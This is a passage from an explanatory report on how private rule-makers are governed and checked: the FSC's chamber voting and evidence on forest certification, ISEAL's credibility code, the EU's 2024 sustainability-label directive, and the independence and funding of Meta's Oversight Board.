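| Environmental chamber | 300 | 240 | 80% |
| Social chamber, North | 160 | 112 | 70% |
| Social chamber, South | 40 | 4 | 10% |

Of the 1,000 members, 806 support the motion. The social chamber's vote is 40% in favour, the average of 70% among its Northern members and 10% among its Southern members. The average across the three chambers, which vote 90%, 80% and 40% in favour, is 70%, above the two-thirds threshold. The motion still fails, because less than half of the social chamber's vote is in favour. Of that chamber's 200 members, 116 support the motion, but its 40 Southern members, nearly all of whom vote no, carry as much weight as its 160 Northern members.

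The arrangement gives each side a reason to stay, because timber companies cannot take over the FSC by signing up hundreds more companies like them, and environmental groups cannot impose a rule that most of the economic chamber rejects. Members can veto changes, as ICANN's Empowered Community can, but they can also propose them. Under rules the FSC (2021) published for an earlier assembly, a motion needed a proposer and two seconders, with each of the three people coming from a different chamber. Once a motion passes, the board must carry it out and may not alter it.

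The drawback is that reform is hard. Members put forward 49 motions for the October 2025 assembly in Panama. They voted on 36 and passed 16.

No moral principle shows that timber interests deserve exactly a third of the votes. Living in a forest doesn't give people a vote either; they have to join the FSC or rely on an organisation that has. A committee of Indigenous peoples advises the board, but this gives them less power than a vote would. Still, the people who pay for the FSC's rules and the people who campaigned for them each hold a veto, which is rare among private rule-makers.

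### A rival from the forest owners

In 1999 European forest owners and industry associations set up what is now the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC). *Does forest management certification halt forest loss at country level?* (Dröge, Depoorter and colleagues, 2025) describes it as more flexible and industry-friendly than the FSC. The FSC applies one set of principles as a minimum everywhere, while PEFC lets national bodies write their own standards and endorses those that meet its benchmark. PEFC's approach can suit local conditions, but it can also turn existing industry practice into the standard. Its voting members are mainly those national bodies, many of them close to the industry. The FSC also follows the ISEAL Alliance's codes for standard-setters, but PEFC does not belong to ISEAL.

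PEFC has grown larger than the FSC. *Forest loss persists despite certification and protection* (Taylor, Evans and Lindenmayer, 2026) puts PEFC's certified area at 262 million hectares in 2013 and 300 million in 2023. The FSC's area fell over the same decade, mainly because it suspended certificates in Russia and Belarus after Russia invaded Ukraine. PEFC also suspended its Russian certificates, but its growth in other countries more than made up for the loss.

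It is hard to tell whether the rivalry raised or lowered standards. Dröge and colleagues cite research showing that the two schemes have moved closer together, which could mean that PEFC became stricter, that the FSC became more lenient, or both. There are signs that PEFC became stricter. It now requires outside audits and forbids illegal logging and the conversion of forest to other uses, much as the FSC does, and it would have had less reason to do so without a stricter competitor that campaigners preferred.

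Competition probably improved PEFC, the weaker scheme, but also limited how demanding the FSC's rules could be. Whenever the FSC's members consider a demanding new rule, they have to ask how many companies would switch to PEFC. Bernstein and Cashore expected this trade-off in the middle phase of a scheme's life, when it needs reluctant firms. The effect of competition remains a matter of judgement, because nobody can observe how the FSC would have developed without a rival.

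### Do certified forests do better?

A company that already manages its forest well can pass an audit cheaply, so it is more likely to apply for one. Anyone who simply compares certified forests with uncertified ones will credit the FSC with differences that existed before certification.

Blackman and colleagues studied this with unusual care in Mexico. They used satellite images to measure annual forest loss from 2001 to 2012 in 3,010 forest properties, 64 of which held an FSC certificate at some point. They compared each property before and after certification, and in some tests they kept only the uncertified properties that most resembled the certified ones in traits such as size, terrain and distance from cities.

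Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter found no sign that certification reduced deforestation, in a study later published in a journal (2018). Their estimates suggested that an extra 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points of forest were cleared each year, but these were too small to distinguish from zero. The result was the same when they analysed regions separately and when they allowed for effects that took years to appear.

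That doesn't prove that certification has no effect. The properties were losing forest on only about 0.11% of their area a year, so there was little loss to prevent, and the margin of error in the main results is too wide to rule out a reduction of roughly a quarter. Satellites that detect cleared land also miss the loss of the best trees from a forest that is still standing.

The effect might be small because certifiers often ask for only minor changes. *Does Forest Certification in Developing Countries Have Environmental Benefits?* (Blackman, Raimondi and Cubbage, 2014) examined 1,162 corrective action requests for 35 certified Mexican forests. Most concerned minor procedures, and they dealt more with social, economic and legal matters than with how people treated the forest. Researchers have found more substantial demands in other countries.

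The best evidence in the FSC's favour comes from a study of mammals in Central Africa, where logging roads let hunters into forest they could not reach before. *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC* (Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) used 474 automatic cameras in 14 logging concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo. It paired seven certified concessions with the nearest similar uncertified ones, and the cameras in each pair ran at the same time, usually for two to three months. They took almost 1.3 million photographs and recorded 55 kinds of mammal.

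Mammals turned up 1.5 times as often in the certified concessions. The gap was much wider for large animals, which hunters prefer and which breed slowly:

| Animals | How often they appeared in certified concessions, relative to uncertified ones |
|---|---|
| Over 100 kg | 2.7 times |
| 30 to 100 kg | 2.5 times |
| 10 to 30 kg | 3.5 times |
| Under 10 kg | No clear difference |
| Forest elephants | 2.5 times |

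The field teams also found fewer snares, cartridges and hunting camps in the certified concessions. This fits Zwerts and colleagues' preferred explanation, that certified companies close old roads, ban the transport of wild meat, supply their workers with other food and send out patrols.

This evidence is good but has some gaps. Fourteen concessions is a small sample, and one certified company refused to let the researchers in. The pairing accounted for differences between places but not between companies. There were no counts from before certification, so a company that had always controlled poaching would look like a success for the FSC. WWF's *New study confirms FSC-certified forests help wildlife thrive in the Congo Basin* discloses that WWF, which helped to found the FSC, supported the research.

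Certified concessions in the Congo Basin have done worse on another measure. *Roadless space is greatly diminished by logging in intact forest landscapes* (2016) reports that the only net losses of roadless forest in its study area since 2007 were in FSC-certified concessions, especially those of two large companies. Well-funded firms may be better able to pay for both certification and roads. The two findings are compatible, because a company can keep poachers off its roads while building more roads through the forest.

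Results elsewhere are mixed. Dröge and colleagues list studies in which certification cut the conversion of natural forest to plantations in Chile by 13%, and others that found no difference in Sweden or in Russia's northern forests. *Inviting oversight* (Rana and Sills, 2024) compared certified and uncertified forests with similar official designations in the Brazilian states of Pará and Rondônia, and found that certification lowered the probability of deforestation.

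Recent studies of whole countries are less encouraging. Dröge and colleagues found that, across more than 113 countries from 2005 to 2019, those with more FSC or PEFC certification did not lose less forest. Taylor and colleagues reached the same conclusion for 2013 to 2023. In its annual report, the FSC instead highlights work by Inoussa Boubacar and Yaya Sissoko, who linked certification to greater forest cover in 70 countries. They used governments' own forest figures, whereas the other two studies used satellite data.

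Country averages are a harsh test of certification, though. About 85% of certified forest is in Europe and North America, while much tropical forest is cleared by farmers and ranchers who would never apply for a certificate. Taylor and colleagues accept that losses might have been worse without certification, and Wood Central, a trade news site, reports that they do not want people to abandon it.

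In Scharpf's terms, the FSC has some output legitimacy as a way to improve logging, particularly where hunting is the main danger, but much less as a way to reduce the deforestation that brought its founders together.

### Who pays the auditor?

Companies pay the certification bodies that inspect them, and a company that finds its auditor too strict can hire another. Even without a bribe, an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to treat a serious breach as a minor one.

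Earthsight, a group that investigates environmental crime, sent the FSC questions about Samise, a timber company operating in the Brazilian Amazon. According to those questions, a federal agency had suspended Samise's right to log for part of 2023. In January 2024 auditors recommended suspending the company's FSC certificate because it had not fixed major breaches, but the certification body, Imaflora, decided not to suspend it.

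FSC's *Company Response* (2026) left it to Imaflora to explain why, because certification bodies, not the FSC, make such decisions. It also confirmed that no specific rule requires a company to tell its auditor when a government suspends its logging rights. Samise's certificate had ended by 24 March 2026, six days before the FSC replied.

That exchange doesn't prove that fees influenced Imaflora, but an outsider can't tell whether they did, and the FSC, whose name is on the label, says the decision belonged to someone else. Separating the rule-maker from the inspector protects inspections from the FSC's own politics, but it also lets the FSC avoid answering for the result.

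The separation is also incomplete, because certification bodies can have a say in the rules they apply. Robinson (2025), who runs the British certifier Soil Association Certification, writes in *FSC General Assembly 2025* that the certifier's experts took part in voting on motions in Panama.

The FSC replies that it doesn't rely on one auditor's honesty. Responding to another critical report in June 2026, it pointed to ASI's checks on certification bodies, site visits, risk assessments and its power to expel offenders, but conceded that every oversight system has limits (FSC, 2026). Dröge and colleagues also say the FSC has stricter rules on auditors' independence than PEFC does.

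Under these safeguards, companies still pay their own auditors. They could instead pay into a common fund and let someone else choose the auditor. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a version of this on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. The study covered factories rather than forests, but forest auditors have the same conflict of interest.

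### False labels and the 2025 votes

Timber fraud exploits a different weakness, which is that each firm in the chain keeps its own records. A trader who buys 100 tonnes of certified wood can sell 150 tonnes as certified if nobody compares the trader's sales with its suppliers' figures. The FSC and ASI make these comparisons, called transaction verification, only for supply chains they consider risky. A current worry is Russian timber entering through China and Türkiye with false papers. The FSC can shut out firms it catches, as it did with a Chinese maker of toilet paper, according to a notice that Earthsight lists.

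Campaigners have long wanted a system that tracks the volumes of every certified firm. At the 2025 assembly, members approved a motion originally titled "Control on False Claims on FSC Products". The version on the FSC's list of successful motions calls for "a roadmap". The FSC will evaluate whether all certificate holders might adopt digital tracking, then discuss it further with members. Meanwhile, it has launched a tracking platform, FSC Trace. The FSC's *Motions Outcomes* also includes a motion to improve how the FSC handles complaints about companies' wider conduct, but it is not on the list of those that passed.

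Greenpeace International, a founding member, let its membership lapse in 2018, arguing that FSC certification no longer protected forests reliably, especially in countries where the rule of law was weak. The FSC regretted the decision and maintained that its shared decision-making was still the best way to improve forestry. The departure weakened the FSC's claim to legitimacy, which depends on having its toughest critics as members. It also left the environmental chamber with one fewer member willing to use the veto.

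The FSC's protection of intact forest landscapes, which are large areas with little human disturbance, was one of Greenpeace's main concerns. In 2014 members had voted to protect the vast majority of each such landscape in certified forests, and the FSC then used 80% as its default. Companies in Canada and the Congo Basin found this very costly. In Panama, members voted to move "beyond fixed thresholds to outcome-based conservation". The FSC had been testing locally adapted rules in pilot projects in four countries, but the process seemed to take too much work to repeat for each landscape, so its staff responded to the motion by proposing a new approach.

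The motion needed more than half of the environmental chamber's vote to pass, so industry did not simply get its way. But outsiders can check a fixed percentage on a map much more easily than they can check an outcome. Dröge and colleagues complain that researchers still lack detailed public data on where certified forests are. In September 2025 the FSC released a tool that lets forest managers add their boundaries to a public map.

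## Who checks the bodies that set voluntary standards?

The FSC relies on other organisations to inspect forests and oversee the inspectors. Somebody also needs to check the FSC itself, because shoppers comparing its logo with a rival's have no practical way to do so. The logos show little about how much inspection is behind them. According to the European Environmental Bureau's *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier*, the EU has 230 ecolabels, and almost half of them have very weak verification or none.

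Careful schemes pay for inspections, so they lose out when buyers can't tell them apart from competitors that make empty promises. This gives them a reason to agree on a test that weak schemes would fail. In the early 2000s, several standard-setters, including the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), founded the ISEAL Alliance to write such a test.

### Who runs ISEAL and who pays for it

ISEAL is a charity registered in England and Wales. Its members elect most of the directors, and the board appoints the rest. ISEAL Alliance's *Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2024) shows income of £6.1 million, of which members contributed £1.3 million. Most of the rest came from foundations and governments. For 2025, ISEAL expected £2.9 million from a British government programme and £2.6 million from a Swiss one. It lists its reliance on a few large donors among its main risks.

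ISEAL could therefore afford to lose the fees of a member that failed its test. Members have power over ISEAL more through their votes than their fees, because the schemes it judges choose most of the people who run it. Members have less control over the rules. A technical committee approves the content of ISEAL's codes, and two-thirds of the committee comes from outside ISEAL's membership. The board then decides only whether the committee followed a sound process.

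### Ten principles

ISEAL first published its Credibility Principles in 2013. ISEAL (2021) revised them after two rounds of consultation, in which 189 people sent comments. ISEAL still uses that version:

| Principle | What a credible scheme does |
|---|---|
| Sustainability impacts | States what it wants to change and how, and concentrates on the most significant problems in its field |
| Collaboration | Works with governments, companies, civil society and other schemes that share its aims |
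| Value creation | Makes taking part worth the cost to users, and keeps that cost down |
| Measurable progress | Collects data that show whether its users are improving |
| Stakeholder engagement | Gives a balanced range of affected people a part in decisions, seeks out overlooked groups and handles complaints fairly |
| Transparency | Publishes enough for outsiders to judge its decisions and results, while protecting confidential information |
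| Impartiality | Looks for conflicts of interest and avoids or reduces them, especially when it assesses users |
| Reliability | Makes sure that assessments are competent, accurate and consistent |
| Truthfulness | Allows only clear claims that people can check, and publishes the evidence for claims about impact |
| Continual improvement | Reviews its aims, methods and results regularly, and changes them in response |

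ISEAL's *Credibility Principles help businesses identify reliable partners to meet sustainability demands* advises companies faced with a "bewildering range" of labels to look for schemes that follow the Credibility Principles. This advice is hard to follow because the principles are too general to audit. ISEAL itself describes them as core values, not criteria for evaluation. The rules an evaluator can apply are in a separate document, the Code of Good Practice for Sustainability Systems.

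### The code and the two kinds of membership

The code took effect in March 2024 and replaced three older codes on setting standards, checking compliance and measuring impacts. A new version in September 2025 clarified the wording but, according to ISEAL, did not change what schemes have to do. ISEAL will review the code again by March 2028.

Most of the code concerns procedure, but part of it concerns results. Within any five-year period, a scheme must publish something on whether it contributes to the outcomes it wants, and some of its research must try to separate its own effect from other causes. It must report bad findings as well as good ones and explain what it will change. It doesn't have to achieve good results, so the FSC could publish a study as discouraging as the one from Mexico, respond to it properly and still comply. Most organisations don't publish and respond to evidence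 against themselves in this way, but readers still have to decide whether a scheme works well enough to deserve their trust.

A scheme can belong to ISEAL without meeting the ISEAL Code. Ordinary members, called Community Members, follow a code of conduct and submit annual progress reports and improvement plans. According to ISEAL's *Our membership*, they have three years to set up a system for monitoring their effects. After a year in good standing, they can apply for a higher status, ISEAL Code Compliant, which requires an independent evaluation. At the end of 2024 ISEAL had 49 Community Members, and 19 organisations held the higher status. A buyer who sees that a scheme is "a member of ISEAL" therefore knows that it has promised to improve, but can't tell whether anyone has found that it complies with the ISEAL Code.

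ISEAL hires the evaluator itself, although members pay fees to take part in the programme. This avoids one weakness of forest certification, where companies choose and pay their own auditors. The evaluator decides whether the member complies, and the member must fix any failures by a deadline.

Two features weaken the check. First, the evaluator works from documents. Second, if a member disputes the findings, the case goes to ISEAL's Membership Committee, which has five to seven people, all of whom work for member organisations, so one scheme's employees help to judge another scheme.

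### From a principle to a check

The rule on consulting people when a standard changes shows how much such an evaluation can establish. It starts from the principle of stakeholder engagement, which says that affected people should have a part in decisions. The code makes this more definite:

- A scheme must hold at least two rounds of public consultation on a new standard and at least one on a revision.
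- Anyone may comment, and the scheme must try to reach groups that face barriers to taking part.
- If too few people respond, or one group stays silent, the scheme must consult further as necessary.
- It must publish the comments, or accurate summaries, and explain how it considered each important issue.
- The body that decides on the standard must include a balanced range of interests, and no single group may control the decision.

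The code suggests 60 days for a first round but does not require it. The Responsible Jewellery Council's *standards development and harmonisation* describes a review with one round of 60 days, "in line with ISEAL requirements".

An evaluator can easily confirm from the files that such a consultation opened and closed on the stated dates and that the scheme published its replies. It is much harder to tell whether the right people knew about it. Suppose a forest standard drops a rule that protects villagers' access to firewood. The scheme posts the draft online in English and Spanish, emails its contacts and receives 200 comments, none from the villagers. The code requires the scheme to look for missing groups, so a good evaluator would ask what it did. But the scheme could show a list of unanswered emails, and standard-setters have no agreed definition of "balanced" for deciding whether that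 was enough.

### Does membership change how schemes behave?

There is little direct evidence that ISEAL's codes change its members' conduct. Comparing members with other schemes doesn't by itself show whether the codes caused any difference, and simple comparisons of certified and uncertified forests have the same flaw. For example, ISEAL's code requires clear procedures for settling disputes, which Axel Marx found to be rare. If members have such procedures more often than average, the code may have led members to adopt them, or ISEAL may have attracted schemes that already had them.

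ISEAL's record of sanctions does not settle the question either. ISEAL lists one current suspension. It suspended the Sustainable Eel Group in September 2025 for failing to report legal proceedings or other important changes, and changes that could affect its compliance. ISEAL has not expelled any member in the past three years. Three members, including the farm certifier GLOBALG.A.P., left voluntarily in that time, and GoodWeave, which certifies rugs made without child labour, gave up its compliant status.

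The absence of expulsions could mean that member schemes behave well, that the checks miss problems, or that schemes leave before ISEAL can expel them. It is also less reassuring because ISEAL paused its independent evaluations when its new code arrived in March 2024 and planned to resume them only in the last quarter of 2025. For about a year and a half, a scheme could keep its compliant status based on its record under the old codes and a commitment to meet the new one.

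A more cynical view is that ISEAL mainly protects established schemes. Consultations, impact studies and evaluation fees cost a new scheme proportionately more than a large one. ISEAL also promotes its approach to governments and companies, so it both judges its members and advocates for them. But if ISEAL is meant to keep rivals out, it does so badly, because schemes can still sell labels when ISEAL denies them the use of its name. PEFC, the FSC's main competitor, has outgrown the FSC without joining ISEAL.

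### Who gave ISEAL the authority?

If people should not trust the FSC until someone has checked it, they may wonder why they should trust ISEAL, which the FSC helped to found. A body that checked ISEAL would itself need checking, and so on. Anyone who offered to certify AI companies would face the same objection.

ISEAL's defenders can reply that it did not invent its own test. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade tells governments to base their product rules on international standards where suitable ones exist, but it doesn't list the bodies whose standards count. In 2000 the WTO committee responsible for the agreement adopted six principles for developing such standards:

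- transparency
- openness
- impartiality and consensus
- effectiveness and relevance
- coherence with other international standards
- attention to the difficulties that developing countries face in taking part

ISEAL drew on these principles for its early code on standard-setting, and its current rules on public drafts, open consultation and consensus still resemble them. This helps ISEAL answer the charge that it made up rules to suit its members, because governments with very different interests had agreed on the principles.

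It does not amount to the WTO's approval. The committee doesn't examine individual schemes, and it can be hard to qualify as an international standard. When Mexico challenged American rules on "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 2012 that a definition agreed by a group of fishing states was not an international standard, because not every WTO member was free to join the group. A private body whose members are companies and campaign groups fits that test even less well. This reply also won't convince anyone who doubts the WTO's own right to rule.

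Another answer is that checkers can check one another, as accreditation bodies, which assess the firms that carry out inspections, already do. Members of IAAC, the regional group for the Americas, send teams to evaluate one another before they accept each other's work. This removes the need for a final authority. Peers know where to look for problems, and a careless member can damage the reputation of all the others. But they may also go easy on each other, since the members they evaluate may later evaluate them. ISEAL's Membership Committee has the same strength and weakness.

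The objection is strongest if authority has to be handed down by someone who already has it. Buchanan and Keohane instead judge a body by its conduct and its openness to challenge. By that test, ISEAL needs critics who can see what it does more than it needs a superior. ISEAL helps these critics by publishing its code and its suspensions. But to judge whether an evaluation was any good, they also need to see the reasoning behind it, and a public list of improvements is a poor substitute for that reasoning.

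ISEAL can also cite recognition by governments. The British and Swiss governments fund its work, which suggests they have some confidence in it. But a government can pay for a programme that helps small farmers without deciding whether ISEAL should judge other people's standards. Recognition counts for more when a government examines the schemes or sets conditions for them in law, as the EU has now done.

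### The EU sets its own conditions

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024), on empowering consumers for the green transition, bans companies from showing consumers a sustainability label unless a public authority created it or a certification scheme stands behind it. The scheme must publish its terms and meet four conditions:

- It is open, on fair and transparent terms, to every trader willing and able to meet its requirements.
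- Its owner consults relevant experts and stakeholders when developing those requirements.
- It has procedures for dealing with breaches, including suspending or withdrawing the label.
- A competent third party, independent of both the scheme's owner and the trader, monitors compliance through an objective procedure.

Clancy (2026) reports in *What to know about the EU's updated anti-greenwashing law* that the ban has applied since 27 September 2026. The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026) explains that the ban also covers labels already on the market, with no further transition period. A company may own the scheme whose label it displays, but the scheme's owner and the third-party checker must be separate legal entities. The Commission's answers are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the directive means.

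These conditions overlap with ISEAL's code but are less detailed. For example, the directive does not set a number of consultation rounds or require a scheme to measure its effects. Each scheme decides how demanding its standard is, so a lenient scheme with proper procedures can pass. The four conditions also do not stop a company from paying the firm that inspects it.

The directive's advantage is that it is legally enforceable. A scheme that fails ISEAL's evaluation can no longer advertise ISEAL's approval but may otherwise carry on. A company that displays a non-compliant label in the EU breaks consumer law, and the authorities don't have to prove that the label influenced anyone's purchase. National governments can now police a field that private bodies had largely policed themselves. It is too early to know how actively they will use this power, and the Commission does not have to report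 on the results until September 2031.

The Commission proposed a second law, the Green Claims Directive, in 2023. It would have required companies to have environmental claims verified before using them, and new private labels to show that they added something to existing ones. ISEAL welcomed stricter rules but criticised parts of this proposal. In June 2025 the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal, and negotiations stopped. C2C Certified's *Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition* (2026) described it in April as "now withdrawn". A revival looks unlikely while the Commission is trying to reduce regulation. It withdrew 18 legislative proposals in November, according to *EU to continue its simplification efforts in 2027* (Bonini, 2026).

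Gros (2026) points out in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* that companies therefore face a ban on unfounded claims without a clear way to prove that a claim is true. This could make private certification more valuable. The directive's ban on vague claims such as "eco-friendly" does not cover wording that forms part of a sustainability label, so a company that wants to advertise its environmental record has a new reason to join a scheme that meets the four conditions. Schemes that already have auditors and complaints procedures are likely to benefit first.

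## Did Meta's Oversight Board become independent of Meta?

The EU now requires a label's inspector to be a separate legal entity from the label's owner. Meta, then called Facebook, voluntarily made a similar separation in 2019, when it set up the Oversight Board, an outside body, to judge its decisions about what people may post. Critics had long objected that one company's staff, and ultimately its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, decided what billions of people could say on Facebook and Instagram. In 2018 Zuckerberg suggested that a kind of supreme court, made up of people who did not work for the company, might make the final decision. The Board began accepting cases in October 2020.

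Legal separation from Meta would mean little if Meta still chose the board's members, paid them and wrote their rules. Meta gave up some of these powers and kept others.

### A trust, a company and a board

Meta first put $130 million into a Delaware trust. Lawfare, a website about law and national security, says the money was meant to fund the board for six years. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't take the money back, although it may swap the trust's assets for others of equal value. The trust owns a company, Oversight Board LLC, which employs the staff and signs contracts with board members, and none of them works for Meta.

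Up to six individual trustees oversee the Oversight Board, alongside a trust company that manages the money. The individual trustees appoint board members and help approve the budget, but they may not interfere in cases. Those listed in the board's *How We Are Governed* include a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court and a former chairman of ICANN, who have reputations of their own to protect.

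The Oversight Board's charter (2023) let Meta choose the first co-chairs, who then chose the other members jointly with Meta. A committee of the board now finds new candidates, the board votes on them, and the trustees appoint them. Members serve three-year terms, up to nine years. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision about content. Meta therefore had a large say in who joined the first board, but it can't choose new members or dismiss one whose decisions it dislikes.

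Meta has more power over the trustees, whom it appoints. Under Facebook's *Oversight Board Trust* (2019), trustees normally served five-year terms, and Meta could make a trustee resign without giving a reason during one six-month window per term. The current agreement, published by the Oversight Board (2026), shortens the first term to two years and later terms to three. Meta can now make a trustee resign during the last six months of any term and the early months of each renewed one. A long-serving trustee is therefore open to dismissal for at least a third of the time, up from about a tenth under the original terms.

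The power to change the rules is more widely shared. The bylaws published by the Oversight Board (2025) divide it according to whom each part concerns:

| Rules | Who can change them |
|---|---|
| Trust agreement | The trustees, with Meta's consent |
| Charter | A majority of the trustees and a majority of the board, with Meta's agreement |
| Bylaws on the board's own workings | Two-thirds of the board, with the trustees' consent, plus Meta's consent for case procedures |
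| Bylaws on Meta's duties | Meta, with the trustees' consent, plus two-thirds of the board if the change would remove a power the board already has |
| Bylaws on how users appeal | Meta, with the trustees' consent, after consulting the board |

The charter defines the board's powers, and Meta must agree to any change in the charter. The board therefore can't give itself new powers, although Meta can't abolish the existing ones by itself.

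### Orders and advice

A user who has lost an appeal to Meta has fifteen days to take the case to the board. If the board accepts it, a five-member panel, with at least one member from the region concerned, decides whether Meta followed its own policies and values. The panel also considers human rights norms on free expression. The rest of the board sees the draft decision and can send the case to a new panel.

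The board's rulings on whether a post stays up or comes down bind Meta, which must comply within seven days unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend policy changes, but Meta only has to respond to these publicly within sixty days and doesn't have to adopt them.

This difference mattered in a case from Cambodia. In June 2023 the board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts, so Hun Sen kept his audience of millions.

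The board also can't raise some questions. It may attach policy advice to a case, but it can issue a general policy opinion only when Meta asks for one. The bylaws exclude WhatsApp, Messenger and Facebook's marketplace from its review. Meta may also withhold information it decides the board doesn't reasonably need. The board therefore can't investigate on its own initiative how Meta's software chooses which posts people see, although those choices affect far more speech than any single removal. Its judgments about how Meta applies its rules also don't settle whether one company should have such power over speech.

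### The suspension of Donald Trump

The board's most famous case began on 6 January 2021, when supporters of Donald Trump, then US president, attacked the Capitol. Facebook removed two of his posts about the attack and blocked him from posting for 24 hours. The next day it extended the block indefinitely. On 21 January, the day after Trump left office, Facebook asked the board whether it had been right to block him indefinitely. It also asked for advice on suspending political leaders.

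The board ruled on 5 May. It agreed that Trump's posts had broken Facebook's rule against praising people engaged in violence, and that the danger of more violence justified blocking him. But it rejected the indefinite suspension because Facebook's published rules contained no such penalty. It gave the company six months to choose a penalty based on clear rules that also applied to other users.

Facebook had asked an outside board to make its hardest decision, and the board returned most of that decision to Facebook. The ruling was a good use of the board's limited power, because if the board had invented a penalty itself, Facebook could have kept making up punishments and asking the board to approve them. Some critics nevertheless thought the board had avoided the question.

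In June 2021 Facebook suspended Trump for two years, backdated to 7 January, and published a scale of penalties for public figures who incite unrest. Meta restored his accounts in early 2023 and dropped the extra restrictions on them in July 2024. In January 2025 it agreed to pay $25 million to settle his lawsuit over the suspension, even though the board had upheld the original decision to block him.

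The case also showed how much the board depends on Meta for information. The board asked Facebook 46 questions. The company declined to answer seven of them and answered two only in part. Some of the unanswered questions were about whether Facebook's design had helped spread Trump's posts.

Facebook gave the board a misleading answer about cross-check, a system that gives prominent users' posts extra review. It said that it used the system for only a small number of decisions. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal*, drawing on documents from the whistleblower Frances Haugen, reported that cross-check had covered at least 5.8 million people in 2020. The board complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming.

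Before the leak, Facebook had rejected a recommendation to publish cross-check's error rates, saying this was not feasible. Afterwards it asked the board for an opinion on the whole system, and in 2023 it accepted 26 of the board's 32 recommendations in full or in part. The board won changes that Meta had resisted, but it probably would not have had the chance without Haugen's leak. Buchanan and Keohane rely on this kind of outside checking.

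### What the numbers measure

The board received more than a million appeals from October 2020 to the end of 2021, and almost 1.3 million more in 2022, according to its annual reports. By May 2026 it had issued over 200 binding rulings, according to *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026). Fewer than one appeal in 10,000 leads to a ruling.

The board overturned Meta's decision in 14 of its first 20 rulings. That shows the board was willing to disagree with its sponsor, but it is weak evidence of how often Meta gets things wrong, since the board picks cases that look important or doubtful.

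Because the board hears so few appeals, it can help most users only by changing Meta's policies. By its own count, Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025 (Turner 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that Meta has implemented about 75% of the board's recommendations.

That figure is hard to check. The board's staff keep a public tracker that separates changes they can confirm from those that Meta merely reports, but Meta holds most of the evidence, and Platformer, a newsletter about technology companies, has reported that Meta isn't always forthcoming with it. The percentage also counts every recommendation equally, so translating the rules into Punjabi, which the board recommended in 2021, adds as much to the total as suspending a head of government would have.

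Some of the changes help people. After advice from the board, Meta gave users more specific notices when it removed their posts because a government had reported them as illegal. Turner reports that the rate at which affected users received a notice rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram over a year. In 2024 Meta also agreed to change how it labels images and videos made or altered with AI.

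Meta has left other requests from the board unmet for years. After Brazil's 2022 election, the board asked Meta to publish measures of how well its efforts to protect elections work. On 20 October 2026, the Oversight Board (2026) complained that Meta still reports how many accounts it removes and how many advertisements it stores, neither of which shows whether it made the right decisions. The board's co-chairs issued the statement in response to two recent mistakes, in which Meta removed an account belonging to the American "No Kings" protest movement and restricted advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva.

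Jan Penfrat, of the campaign network European Digital Rights, told reporters that effective oversight would have to be "a lot bigger and a lot faster" (Dawn, *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*, 2025). He also wanted a body with the power to change how Meta's platforms work. The Oversight Board concedes in *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like".

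### Meta changes its rules without asking

In January 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would replace professional fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate comments on misleading posts. Meta also relaxed its rules on speech about subjects such as immigration and gender identity.

These were among the most important content decisions Meta had made since creating the board, and they took the board by surprise (Hetzner 2025, *Meta's oversight board blindsided by Mark Zuckerberg's decision*). Meta had broken no rule, because the charter does not require it to consult the board before changing a policy.

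The board at first welcomed Meta's rethinking of fact-checking. In April it was much more critical, saying Meta had acted hastily and should study the effects of the changes. BusinessWorld's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* reports that Meta was still sending the board a steady stream of cases.

The board's rulings that month were harder to interpret. It ordered Meta to remove three posts from Britain's 2024 anti-immigrant riots, but a majority let Meta leave up two videos attacking transgender people. *The Meta Oversight Board in the Trump Era* (2025), a legal commentary in Verfassungsblog, argued that the board was becoming more permissive towards harmful speech. If so, it may have been following Meta. But the argument rested on six decisions, and members whose charter puts free expression first could have reached the same results without any pressure.

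Meta did not bring back its American fact-checkers. It asked the board what to consider before introducing Community Notes in other countries, taking for granted that it would introduce them somewhere. In September 2026 Meta announced a test of the notes in sixteen Latin American countries. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that Meta wants the notes to become its standard way of adding context to misleading posts.

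The Oversight Board (2026) credited Meta with following its advice to test the notes system before expanding it. But Meta had not sent the first report the board requested, on how it would judge the risks in each country. Meta had also told the board that notes and fact-checking served different purposes, yet its announcement of the test mentioned phasing out fact-checking.

The board kept its freedom to criticise Meta, and Meta followed some of its advice on how to carry out the new policy. But the board had almost no influence over whether Meta adopted the policy.

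### The money after 2028

Meta has promised the board money four times:

| Year | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 2019 | $130 million |
| 2022 | $150 million |
| 2024 | At least $30 million a year for three years |
| 2026 | A reported $13 million, to keep the board running through 2028 |

Most reports put Meta's 2024 funding commitment to the board at $30 million a year, though BusinessWorld reported $35 million. In April 2025 a Meta spokesperson said the commitment had not changed.

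A year later, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly for 2026 and planned further cuts in 2027 and 2028. Meta had also told members that it might stop paying after 2028. It was referring fewer cases and policy questions to the board, and staff expected more layoffs. The 2024 promise only set a minimum, so it is unclear whether the cuts broke it.

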